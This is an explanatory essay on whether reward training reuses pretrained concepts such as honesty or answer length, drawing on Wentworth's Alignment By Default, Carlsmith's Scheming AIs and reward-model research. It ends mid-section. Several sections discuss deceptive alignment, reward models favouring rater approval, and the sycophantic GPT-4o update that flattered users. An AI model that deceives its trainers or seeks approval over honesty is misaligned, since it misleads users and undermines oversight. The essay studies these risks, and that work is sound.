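# Whether reusing a pretrained concept is the cheapest way for gradient descent to fit a reward signal

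## What does it mean for training to reuse a concept?

Training reuses a concept when it fits new data by connecting a network's behaviour to something the network already represents, instead of building new structure. The question of reuse comes up mostly with large language models, because developers train them in stages. A long first stage on human text leaves the model with representations of many things people write about, possibly including honesty and what is good for people. A later and usually much shorter stage rewards some answers over others. The essay *Alignment By Default* sets out an argument for optimism about AI, in which the later stage may simply connect behaviour to the representation of human values left by the first.

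### Weights, loss and the stages of training

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The model converts text into numbers, each layer combines those numbers using its weights and passes the result on, and the last layer gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

Training needs a measure of error. This is the loss, a single number that is low when the network's outputs match the data. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and each step moves all the weights a short distance the other way:

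new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

Gradient descent uses only the local slope and does not search the possible solutions for the one a person would find natural, so where it ends up depends a good deal on where it starts.

Pretraining starts from random weights and trains a network on a very large body of text, using a loss that measures how badly it predicts each next token. Fine-tuning is any further training of the pretrained network, on examples or on a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with governors, senators and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, produces only the name and the dates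 in office. Fine-tuning changed the output, but the base model already contained the fact.

Fine-tuning also tends to take smaller steps and use less compute than pretraining. Lambert reports that OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning on example answers. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. These figures make it plausible, but do not establish, that fine-tuning mostly redirects what the model has already learned. Lambert, however, expects reinforcement learning to take a growing share of the computing budget.

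### The two places where training fits a reward

A reward is a number that a person or a program assigns to an answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people score answers inconsistently, so developers show them two answers at a time and ask which is better. The developers then train a reward model, a network that predicts those judgements and can score answers no person has seen.

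The usual reward model is itself a pretrained language model with one small addition. Developers attach what Lambert calls a linear head, a single row of weights *w* that turns the model's final internal state *h* into a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The loss for a pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the difference between the scores becomes a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Only the gap counts: adding ten to every score leaves the loss exactly where it was.

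The second fit happens in the policy, the model that writes the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) calls a verification function. This works only where a program can tell whether an answer is correct, which excludes most questions about honesty or what is good for people.

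Training can lead the reward model to use one concept to score answers and the policy to use a different one to produce them. If the reward model ends up scoring answers by their length, the policy trains on those scores, however well the policy represents honesty.

### How a network represents a concept

For any input, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. How far the point lies along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and pushing the point along it should change what the model does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the hypothesis at length in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

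The linear representation hypothesis has wide support for some concepts but is false as a claim about all of them. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list positive findings that include truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They also collect counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Reuse also requires that a concept exist before training on the reward begins, so a pretrained concept is one the network already represents in a readable form by then. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work on checkpoints saved during pretraining, in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early on.

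Researchers read such a concept with a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its activations on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fit a row of weights that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest method is to subtract the average activation on dishonest statements from the average on honest ones and use the difference as the weights. The head of a reward model has the same form as a linear probe. It is in effect a probe for whether people preferred an answer, except that training usually adjusts the network beneath it as well.

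A probe's results depend on how the researcher frames the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. The network had represented the board in terms of the player to move, but the researchers first looked for piece color.

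Honesty has a similar complication. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. A general honesty direction may well exist, but a probe trained on plain facts will not necessarily find it, and the lies it misses are the kind users tend to reward.

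### Why a readable concept may guide nothing

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues compare some of this unused information to leftovers from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from an image network that counts objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the network's state that covered the objects, yet those parts had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the same parts did influence the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. A probe's failure to read a concept is therefore also weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

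To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to remove the concept's direction from the activations, or add more of it, and see how the behaviour changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they had instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They broke the activations into 16,384 smaller features and ranked these in two ways, by how much the probe weighted each one and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's True/False answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped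 1 percent. On statements held back from the ranking, the gap between the first two groups persisted but shrank, to 12 percent against 8.5.

"Pointing", then, means changing weights so that a concept the network already represents guides its behavior. A probe for honesty may be equally accurate before and after such a change, but removing the honesty direction would affect the scores or the answers only after the change.

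### Three ways to fit the same thumbs

Suppose a pretrained model has a direction for "this answer is honest". Its developers have thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. For each of many questions, they pair an answer that got a thumbs-up with one that got a thumbs-down, then attach a head to the model and train it on the pairs as a reward model. OpenAI used similar data in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to the combined changes weakening the main reward signal, and to user feedback sometimes favouring agreeable answers.

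Training could fit the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by reusing the network's existing concept of honesty. The head's weights would align with the honesty direction, so honest answers would score higher, and the network would not have to learn to detect anything new. In this example, honesty is the value concept, meaning the pretrained concept that the trainers want behaviour to follow.

It could also point at answer length. If users tend to give their thumbs-up to fuller answers, length predicts the thumbs, and it is easy to find in activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared concise (171 words on average) and padded (477 words) versions of correct answers to school mathematics questions. They subtracted the average activations to get a length direction in each of five reward models. Removing that direction significantly reduced the models'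 length bias, so length had been affecting the scores. One older model had favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it. The experiment shows what pointing at length would look like, but it used finished reward models and does not show that pretraining put the direction there. Length is a rival concept, meaning another pretrained concept that fits the same reward data about as well as the value concept. A more troublesome rival is the rater concept, "what the person or program giving the score will approve", which nearly describes what the thumbs record.

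Training could instead build a new detector. Gradient descent would then alter the layers beneath the head until they computed something the pretrained model did not represent, perhaps an odd combination of phrasing, topic and type of user that happens to match these particular ratings. A large network has ample capacity for this, and such a detector might fit the training pairs better than honesty or length does.

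A real reward model can mix all of these, with some weight on honesty, some on length and some on newly built structure.

### Reuse against building, and concept against concept

The example raises two separate questions. The first is whether training reuses a concept already in the network or builds a new one. The second is whether the reused concept, if there is one, is honesty or length. Both are about which of the solutions that fit the data gradient descent favours, and any answer has to specify the measure it uses to compare them.

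The optimistic argument depends on two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Reusing an existing concept must be easier than building a new detector, and reusing honesty must be easier than reusing other existing concepts, such as length. Evidence that fine-tuning nearly always reuses existing structure would support only the first claim, because fitting the reward with the concept of length is also reuse. No concept that pretraining has already supplied needs a new detector, so this advantage doesn't favor honesty over length.

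The training loss can be the same whether a reward head relies on honesty or length. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and the preferred answer in every training pair is one unit more honest and one unit longer. A head with a weight of 2 on honesty and 0 on length gives a score gap of 2, so the predicted probability of the preferred answer is σ(2), or about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Weights of 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or any other two that add up to 2 give the same results, and more pairs of this kind would not distinguish them. The heads differ when a user asks a question where the honest reply is a short "I don't know" and the alternative is a long invention. If the honest reply is one unit more honest and one unit shorter, the honesty-weighted head gives it a probability of 0.88, the length-weighted head gives it 0.12, and the evenly split head gives it 0.5.

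Several papers describe versions of this problem. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that remain equally plausible given the feedback. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that perform alike on data similar to the training data but differently on other data, and concludes that further testing on similar data is not a reliable way to choose among them. In a small experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. When four of the five were always fruit, "not a fruit" fitted the training data as well as "the odd one out". Reward models trained on one food category often did no better than chance on the others, probably because they had learned the narrower rule.

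For some pairs in real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, honesty and length will predict different ratings. The loss will then be lower for whichever concept better matches the ratings, including the mistaken ones. If users often approve of pleasant falsehoods, moving away from honesty can lower the loss. Where the concepts fit about equally well, the outcome depends on what the network learned in pretraining and on the path gradient descent takes from there.

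## How does the argument for cheap reuse run?

The argument's best-known version comes from John Wentworth, whom Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduces as an independent AI alignment researcher. In *Alignment By Default*, an essay from August 2020, Wentworth asks what would happen if developers kept scaling up deep learning and using whatever seemed to work, with no special method for giving an AI human values. Wentworth thinks a good outcome is plausible but unlikely. The reasoning rests on four premises:

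1. After pretraining, the network represents human values in a simple form.
2. The reward data agree with human values closely enough that a learner scores well by using this representation.
3. Using the representation is easier for training than building something new.
4. The data are too poor for training to find anything that fits better, in particular a model of how people produced the data.

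If all four premises hold, training connects behaviour to the concept of human values that the network already has. Wentworth spends most of the essay on premise 1 and the tension between premises 2 and 4. He says little about premise 3 beyond remarking that a learner with access to such a representation "can easily score well" by using it.

A concept is "simple" here if a short description, such as "this neuron" or "this direction in the activations", is enough to locate it inside the network. The argument therefore compares ways of fitting the reward signal by their description length. Wentworth does not show that gradient descent favours those with short descriptions.

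### From prediction to a simple representation

Wentworth begins with a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything those people do, so in one sense it contains their values. But anyone who wanted to train an AI on those values would first have to work out which patterns of molecules correspond to them. Wentworth calls this correspondence the embedding of values in the model. The model's predictive power guarantees that an embedding exists, but it could be extremely complicated.

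A molecular simulation of a forest has no part that represents "tree". Neural networks trained only to predict often do have such a part, sometimes a single neuron, and it appears across different architectures and datasets. Since a simulation can be accurate without one, something besides accuracy must explain why networks form it.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. A person across a field can see a tree's height and shape but can learn nothing about the position of each molecule, because noise in the air between them wipes out that information. An abstraction is natural if it captures everything that matters at a distance and stays much the same whatever counts as "far away". A molecular simulation doesn't need such summaries because it tracks every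 detail, but real networks have far less capacity, so they do better by passing the summary along.

Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction for the same reason, and that values are part of the information it carries, much as a branching pattern is part of "tree". Wentworth thinks this holds even if evolution assembled human values haphazardly, out of whatever helped people reproduce, because evolution assembled trees just as haphazardly and "tree" is still a natural abstraction.

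A reviewer on LessWrong, where the essay is posted, illustrates how a natural concept makes it possible to learn from a few examples. Suppose someone who shares no language with you points at one power outlet and then at another. You will conclude that they mean power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both fit. The reviewer adds that naturalness comes in degrees and depends partly on the learner, since every learning algorithm finds some kinds of pattern sooner than others. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* also treats naturalness as a matter of degree. It considers a concept more natural if more learning algorithms favour it and if it is easier to locate in their models of the world.

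The theory behind natural abstraction is incomplete. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. They formally proved several of the theoretical results and criticised the programme's progress. Wentworth largely accepted their complaint that several key claims lacked theoretical support. One was that natural abstractions are low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can express them. Wentworth had based this on intuitions from physics and now says it is arguably not true in general. Premise 1 depends on a similar claim, because a summary that takes millions of numbers to express would not be simple to point at. The question remained Wentworth's main focus, according to *The Plan* (2023), but Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that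 the whole field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers.

### Whether networks share human concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, is much more pessimistic than Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) attributes most of this difference to their views on natural abstraction. As Wentworth reads him, Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to think in concepts alien to people, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives that view a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right. If it is, premise 1 fails, and so does almost any plan that requires an AI to hold a human concept faithfully.

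Yudkowsky replied that how well an AI's concepts match ours depends on the kind of concept. A distinct representation of electrons in an AI would not surprise Yudkowsky, since people and AI both have to predict a world that contains electrons. Yudkowsky expects a worse match for concepts about actions, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective because what counts as easy depends on what takes the thinker effort. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. As a participant in the discussion pointed out, people care a great deal about their own experiences and about having some control over their own futures.

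A year and a half later, in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth partly agreed, saying that an AI that predicts people may well need the human version of such a concept but will use it very differently from the way a person does. Another commenter expects AI systems that predict people well to represent human values fairly explicitly, but sees little reason for those representations to be related to the AI's own values by default. Both replies support the claim that the concept exists, but if they are right, pointing the AI at it is a larger step. A network that uses a concept of kindness to predict what a character in a novel will do next does not yet use it to choose its own answers.

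Evidence from inside language models is mixed. One commenter argued that the recognisable concepts researchers had extracted from Claude and GPT-4 came close to settling the matter in Wentworth's favour. The GPT-4 paper's first author disagreed, having worked on a team that found a neuron in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, that seemed to respond to the word "stop". Most instances of "stop" did not activate it, but phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop" did. Researchers often label a feature by the examples that activate it most strongly, which can make it seem to match a concept more closely than it does. A direction that seems to represent "good for people" in its strongest examples could likewise represent something narrower.

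### Which "human values"?

Even if networks share most human concepts, "human values" could mean several things, and the reviewer who gave the power-outlet example distinguishes two. The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. The reviewer doubts that this is a natural abstraction, because a person could look at ten examples of it without recognising what they had in common. The second is human values as people ordinarily use the term. A model trained on language will have a concept for that, whether or not Wentworth's theory is correct, because people write about it so often.

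But the everyday concept of human values may be a poor target. The reviewer calls it a mess of contradictions and expects that an AI maximising "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase would produce many displays of virtue but do little to improve anyone's life. So premise 1 is easiest to defend for the version of human values that developers would least want an AI to maximise.

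In reply, Wentworth made a partial concession. He is fairly confident that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than the category "tree" does. This is a weaker claim than premise 1, because a network could have excellent concepts of people, pain and promises without any single direction for what is good.

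A second reviewer suggested that the argument could work without a ready-made concept of human values, provided that human values take little extra description once the network has its other concepts. The reviewer put this in terms of sample complexity, the number of labelled examples a learner needs. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the list of candidate rules, so singling out one rule from 2ᴷ candidates takes at least K labels. If defining human values took a million bits starting from raw text but only a thousand starting from concepts the network already had, the minimum would fall from a million labels to a thousand. Wentworth agreed that the argument needs only this low additional complexity.

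This version is more plausible, but it proves less. If training has to assemble human values from simpler concepts, it is still building a new concept, even if the simpler ones help. Pretraining also reduces the number of labels needed to learn rival concepts, such as answer length. The reviewer also noted that pretraining cannot eliminate the need for labels. The learner still needs some data and an assumption about how the data relate to human values, and that assumption can be wrong.

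Much of this dispute disappears when the target is narrower than human values as a whole. Honesty, for example, has a reasonably stable ordinary meaning, and researchers have found directions for truthfulness in several language models. The first reviewer also recommends aiming at particular concepts, such as "I am following human norms". The reviewer warns, however, that researchers still have to learn how to choose the right concepts and how to detect when they fail in unfamiliar situations.

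### The window between useless labels and revealing ones

Premises 2 and 4 concern the reward data. Any method of collecting data about what people want gives only a proxy for it, which includes mistakes. Wentworth suggests that bad data might help. If the labels are noisy enough, human values will fit them about as well as the proxy does. A learner that already has a simple representation of human values could then use them, in Wentworth's phrase, "as a proxy for our proxy" to predict the labels, without ever learning a model of the labelling process that would predict them better.

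The argument only works if the labels are good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how people produced them. Wentworth says that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and that most training objectives probably don't, because even a little data would be enough to distinguish them from human values.

The window depends on the amount of data. Suppose that human values and the raters' actual habits favour the same answer in 98 percent of pairs, and that careless clicks then flip one label in five. In a set of 200 pairs, the value concept and the rater concept will disagree on about four. With exactly four disagreements, there is an 18 percent chance that the value concept matches the labels at least as well as the rater concept does. In 20,000 pairs, the two concepts will disagree on about 400, and the labels will match the rater concept on roughly 320 of those. Careless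 clicks are just as common in the larger set, but they no longer hide the raters' habits, so random noise protects the value concept only while data are scarce. If careless clicks were the only errors, human values would be the best available predictor however many labels there were, and the learner would not need a window.

Wentworth also assumes that the learner would have to work out the labelling process for itself. But human text contains much about graders, reviewers and what pleases them, so a pretrained network may already have the rater concept. Premise 3 would then give no reason to expect training to avoid that concept.

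### What the probabilities refer to

Wentworth attached numbers to the argument, and each depends on different conditions.

| Claim in *Alignment By Default* | Estimate | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|
| A broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, ends up with a simple embedding of human values | about 70% | no further condition |
| Training on data about what people want produces an aligned AI by this path | 10–20% | the simple embedding existing |
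| The whole path works in the short term | about 10% | AI development continuing on its 2020 course |
| The whole path works in the long term | perhaps half of that | the same |

Multiplying the first two estimates gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with the overall figure of about 10 percent. Most of the doubt comes from the training step. Even there, Wentworth is counting on some trial and error, with developers trying various objectives and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. Wentworth thinks this would most likely fail by selecting for systems that look as if they work, which is the proxy problem again with the developers as the raters. The long-term path is also weak because it relies on the first aligned AI to align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to tell whether the first one was aligned.

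Wentworth later explained that the 70 percent referred to the inputs to human values and the general hypothesis about natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85 percent. This figure applies to a narrower claim than the one in the essay. The 10 to 20 percent estimate still assumes a simple embedding of human values themselves, so multiplying it by the new figure would overstate the chance of success. The first reviewer thought even the original 10 percent was much too high.

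### When only the pointing is left

In 2023 David Wheaton gave a more confident version of the argument, with large language models in mind. Wheaton argued that deceptive alignment has less than a 1 percent chance of arising by default in transformative AI. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers did not intend, knows it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue those goals later. Wheaton's training target is also more modest than human values, since developers would train the model to follow directions within ethical limits. A pretrained model already represents both concepts, so training only has to point the model's goals at them.

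Part of the case rests on how gradient descent works. Deceptive alignment requires both a long-term goal and an awareness of being in training, and Wheaton argues that neither is any use for deception without the other. As a simple model, let *g* be the strength of the goal and *a* the degree of awareness, and let the benefit to training be *g* × *a*. The slope with respect to *g* is then *a*, and the slope with respect to *a* is *g*, so if both start at zero, gradient descent doesn't push the model towards either. Pointing at an existing concept, however, can lower the loss straight away. The calculation leaves out other reasons for *g* or *a* to grow, such as developers deliberately training models towards long-term goals. Wheaton expects developers to do this, but only after shorter tasks have given the models time to acquire the intended goal.

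Wheaton's argument needs almost the opposite kind of data from Wentworth's, which requires labels too poor to separate human values from the proxy. Wheaton relies on training examples where a model with the intended goal and one with a proxy goal would behave differently, because those examples correct the proxy. Wheaton also argues that a flawed concept will improve once the model's goal points at it, since any mistake that lowers reward pushes training to refine the concept.

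Both steps assume that the scores are right. If raters reward pleasant falsehoods, both steps would favour the rater concept. Wheaton doubted that any proxy could fit varied training data almost perfectly, but the rater concept might. One commenter objected that producing actions people will rate highly is an extremely simple objective for a model that represents its own training. Wheaton's estimate does not cover that case because it explicitly excludes models that pursue reward directly. The argument may therefore give reason to think deceptive alignment is less likely, but it does not settle whether a model would learn to be honest or to seek approval.

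Forethought's more recent *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* restates the argument far more tentatively, in a suggestion that begins with "Maybe". If developers do not fully succeed in aligning a model, training might still more easily instil values that are common in the pretraining text, because the model would only have to learn "a pointer" to a clear and detailed part of what it already knows. The same notes list honesty as a value that training could easily lose, especially on subjects where raters hold strong but mistaken opinions. Honesty is surely common in human text, so by these two suggestions it would be among the easiest values to point to and also among those that rewards most often discourage.

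Wentworth and Yudkowsky turn out to agree about pointing. In his reply to the 2024 comparison, Yudkowsky raised a separate worry that even if a human concept has a manageable counterpart inside an AI, current machine learning may be unable to point the AI at it reliably. He guessed that this was their larger disagreement. Wentworth answered that they hardly disagreed about this, because he does not expect this style of training to "robustly point an AI in any builder-intended direction". He has more hope for methods such as "retargeting the search", in which researchers would find the relevant concept inside a network and direct the system at it themselves, instead of leaving the choice of concept to gradient descent.

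## What makes a solution cheap for gradient descent?

A solution is cheap if gradient descent tends to find it rather than other solutions that fit the same data. Wentworth's argument compares solutions by the length of their descriptions, but gradient descent follows only the local slope of the loss. Researchers have proposed at least six quantities that might predict which solution it reaches. By most of these measures, pointing at a pretrained concept is cheaper than building a new one, but which pretrained concept is cheapest depends much more on the measure used.

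### Description length

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two notions of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program needed to write a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which depends on the programming language and can't be computed in general. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity because a network has a limited number of weights, and an algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other work that raises reward.

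Carlsmith then estimates what a concept like honesty could cost. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 percent of them to concepts of that complexity, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The cost per concept is then at most

0.01 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters

or a millionth of the model. Strictly, this bounds the average concept, and honesty could cost more than the average. But the exact figure matters little, because the network pays this cost in pretraining. A model needs the concept of honesty to predict human text, whatever goals it later acquires. Even a model that only pretends to share its trainers' aims has to represent what those aims are. So the relevant quantity is the extra description a solution needs once the network already has its model of the world:

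extra cost = K(solution, given the pretrained network)

Pointing to a concept requires enough information to pick it out from the others available. If the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, giving each its own label takes log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits per label. With an efficient labelling scheme, the average concept therefore needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith regards this picture of labels and pointers as a toy, and thinks what it takes to repurpose a concept is even harder to estimate than what it takes to represent it.

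Measured by description length, pointing at honesty takes about 50 bits, while building the concept afresh might take up to a million parameters. A pointer to answer length would be similarly short. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why a complex concept should be harder to point at than a simple one, once the network has both. If networks stored simple concepts under shorter labels, pointing at length would probably take fewer bits than pointing at honesty, but that is a guess about how networks store concepts.

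Fifty bits is tiny as a share of the network but can still decide between two concepts when data are scarce. The minimum description length principle, a standard rule for choosing between models, adds two costs:

total = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model

In the earlier illustration of 20,000 pairs, the labels match the rater concept on 320 of the 400 pairs where it disagrees with the value concept. If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8, each label it gets wrong takes log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2 more bits to encode than one it gets right. The value concept gets 240 more labels wrong than the rater concept, so it needs 480 more bits, and shortening a 50-bit pointer can't offset that. In 200 pairs with the same proportions, the difference is only about 5 bits, which a slightly shorter pointer would offset.

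Whether gradient descent selects for short descriptions is uncertain. One theoretical result, the Levin bound, limits the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function *f*:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−K(*f*) + constant)

Carlsmith suspects that this is nearly trivial, since anything a distribution makes probable is easy to encode for that reason. He is more impressed by experiments in which random weights tended to produce simple functions, by a practical measure of compressibility. But a pretrained network's weights are far from random, so those results may not apply to it.

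Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity that researchers can compute from an actual training run. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it learns from that example and subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the excess description length:

EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final test loss)

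It measures how many bits of useful structure training has written into the weights. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per label to 0.2. The excess over the final loss adds up to about 20 bits if this takes 50 examples, and about 2,000 bits if it takes 5,000. Donoway and colleagues propose the measure to separate eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. They caution that it concerns prediction and does not identify any representation inside the network, so reuse would produce a low value, but that value would not reveal which concept training had reused. The formula also connects description length to speed, because a model that learns quickly accumulates little excess loss. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a related result, that the excess loss during training sets an upper limit on a description length for the trained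 weights.

A reward signal carries little information for specifying a new concept. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that reinforcement learning supplies about one bit per attempt, since the model learns little more than whether the attempt succeeded. At that rate, one of the company's experiments, with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, would supply about 320,000 bits. That is more than enough for a 50-bit pointer to an existing concept but too little to specify a million new parameters, even at one bit each. Longer runs supply more bits, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts. A new concept might also need far fewer than a million parameters.

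### Size of the weight change

Another way to compare solutions is by how far they are from the pretrained weights. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ for the fine-tuned ones, the distance between them is

‖θ − θ₀‖ = √(sum of the squared changes to every weight)

Researchers also count how many weights changed, or measure the rank of the change to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions that the change reads from and writes to. A rank-1 change has the form *b aᵀ*, where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers. When activations *h* arrive, it adds

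*b* × (*a* · *h*)

to the layer's output. It reads how far the activations lie along *a* and pushes the output by that amount along *b*. If *a* is the honesty direction and *b* is a direction that affects which answer the model gives, this is pointing in its simplest form. For a matrix of 4096 by 4096 weights, *a* and *b* together have 8,192 numbers, while an unrestricted change has about 16.8 million.

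Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts fine-tuning to changes of this kind. It freezes each pretrained matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*

where γ is a fixed scale. *LoRA* (2021) reports that this can cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, and that on several models it performed as well as full fine-tuning or better.

A related measure is intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only *d* numbers and used a fixed random projection *P* to spread them across all the weights:

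θ = θ₀ + *P*(θ_d)

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* that reaches 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, it was 207 on a paraphrase-recognition task and 774 on a much larger set of question pairs. In a smaller RoBERTa trained from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used those tasks. "Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" interprets *d* as the length of the task's description given the pretrained network. This is close to the quantity that matters for Carlsmith's argument, which is how much a solution requires beyond what the pretrained network already has.

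Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer trainable parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 parameters, and accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions with the same number of parameters reached only 83 percent. The method rescales and mixes the directions that each pretrained matrix already uses most heavily, so the update has little capacity to create a new detector. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, such as by writing longer solutions. That would be reuse, but the reused feature might be solution length. The results cover only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, which may have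 seen similar problems in pretraining.

These experiments show that small solutions exist, but not that gradient descent reaches them when it can change all the weights without restriction. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that ordinary supervised and reinforcement learning both made full-rank changes to the weights. An earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes few weights came, in their setting, from rounding. The number format used in training was too coarse to record small changes, and training in a finer format reached the same performance without the sparsity. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, so ordinary training evidently makes full-rank changes even when low-rank ones would be enough.

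Distance in weight space is also a poor guide to what a change does. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed a trained LoRA update in two ways, at about one bit per number. One version stayed slightly closer to the original weights, with a relative error of 0.54 against 0.56, but kept only 3 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning, while the other kept 86 percent. David et al. also measured how many bits an update needs to keep 90 percent of its effect, and the ranking of three datasets by this measure changed with the base model. An estimate of how easily one network learns honesty may therefore not carry over to another.

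Counting the weights changed, or the rank of the change, favours reusing an existing concept over building a new one. These counts can't separate two existing concepts such as honesty and length, because a rank-1 change aimed at either has 8,192 numbers. However, the distance the weights must move can differ between the two. If preferred and rejected answers differ by *s* units along a concept's direction, a reward head needs a weight of 1/*s* on that direction to turn the difference into one point of score. A concept with a larger *s* therefore needs a smaller change.

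### Speed

Gradient descent moves first and fastest where the slope is steepest, so the size of the first gradient along each solution is the measure closest to what the algorithm does. For a reward head whose weights start at zero, the model gives both answers in every pair a probability of one half. The gradient of the loss is then

−½ × average of (*h* of the preferred answer − *h* of the rejected answer)

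Suppose a concept's direction is perpendicular to the others, and the two answers always differ by *s* along it. If the answer with more of the concept is the preferred one in a fraction *p* of pairs, the initial push towards that concept is

½ × *s* × (2*p* − 1)

Here *s* is the feature strength and *p* the predictivity. If honesty has a strength of 1 and agrees with the labels 90 percent of the time, and length has a strength of 3 and agrees 80 percent of the time, the push is 0.4 towards honesty and 0.9 towards length. The weight on length grows more than twice as fast at first, although honesty is the better predictor.

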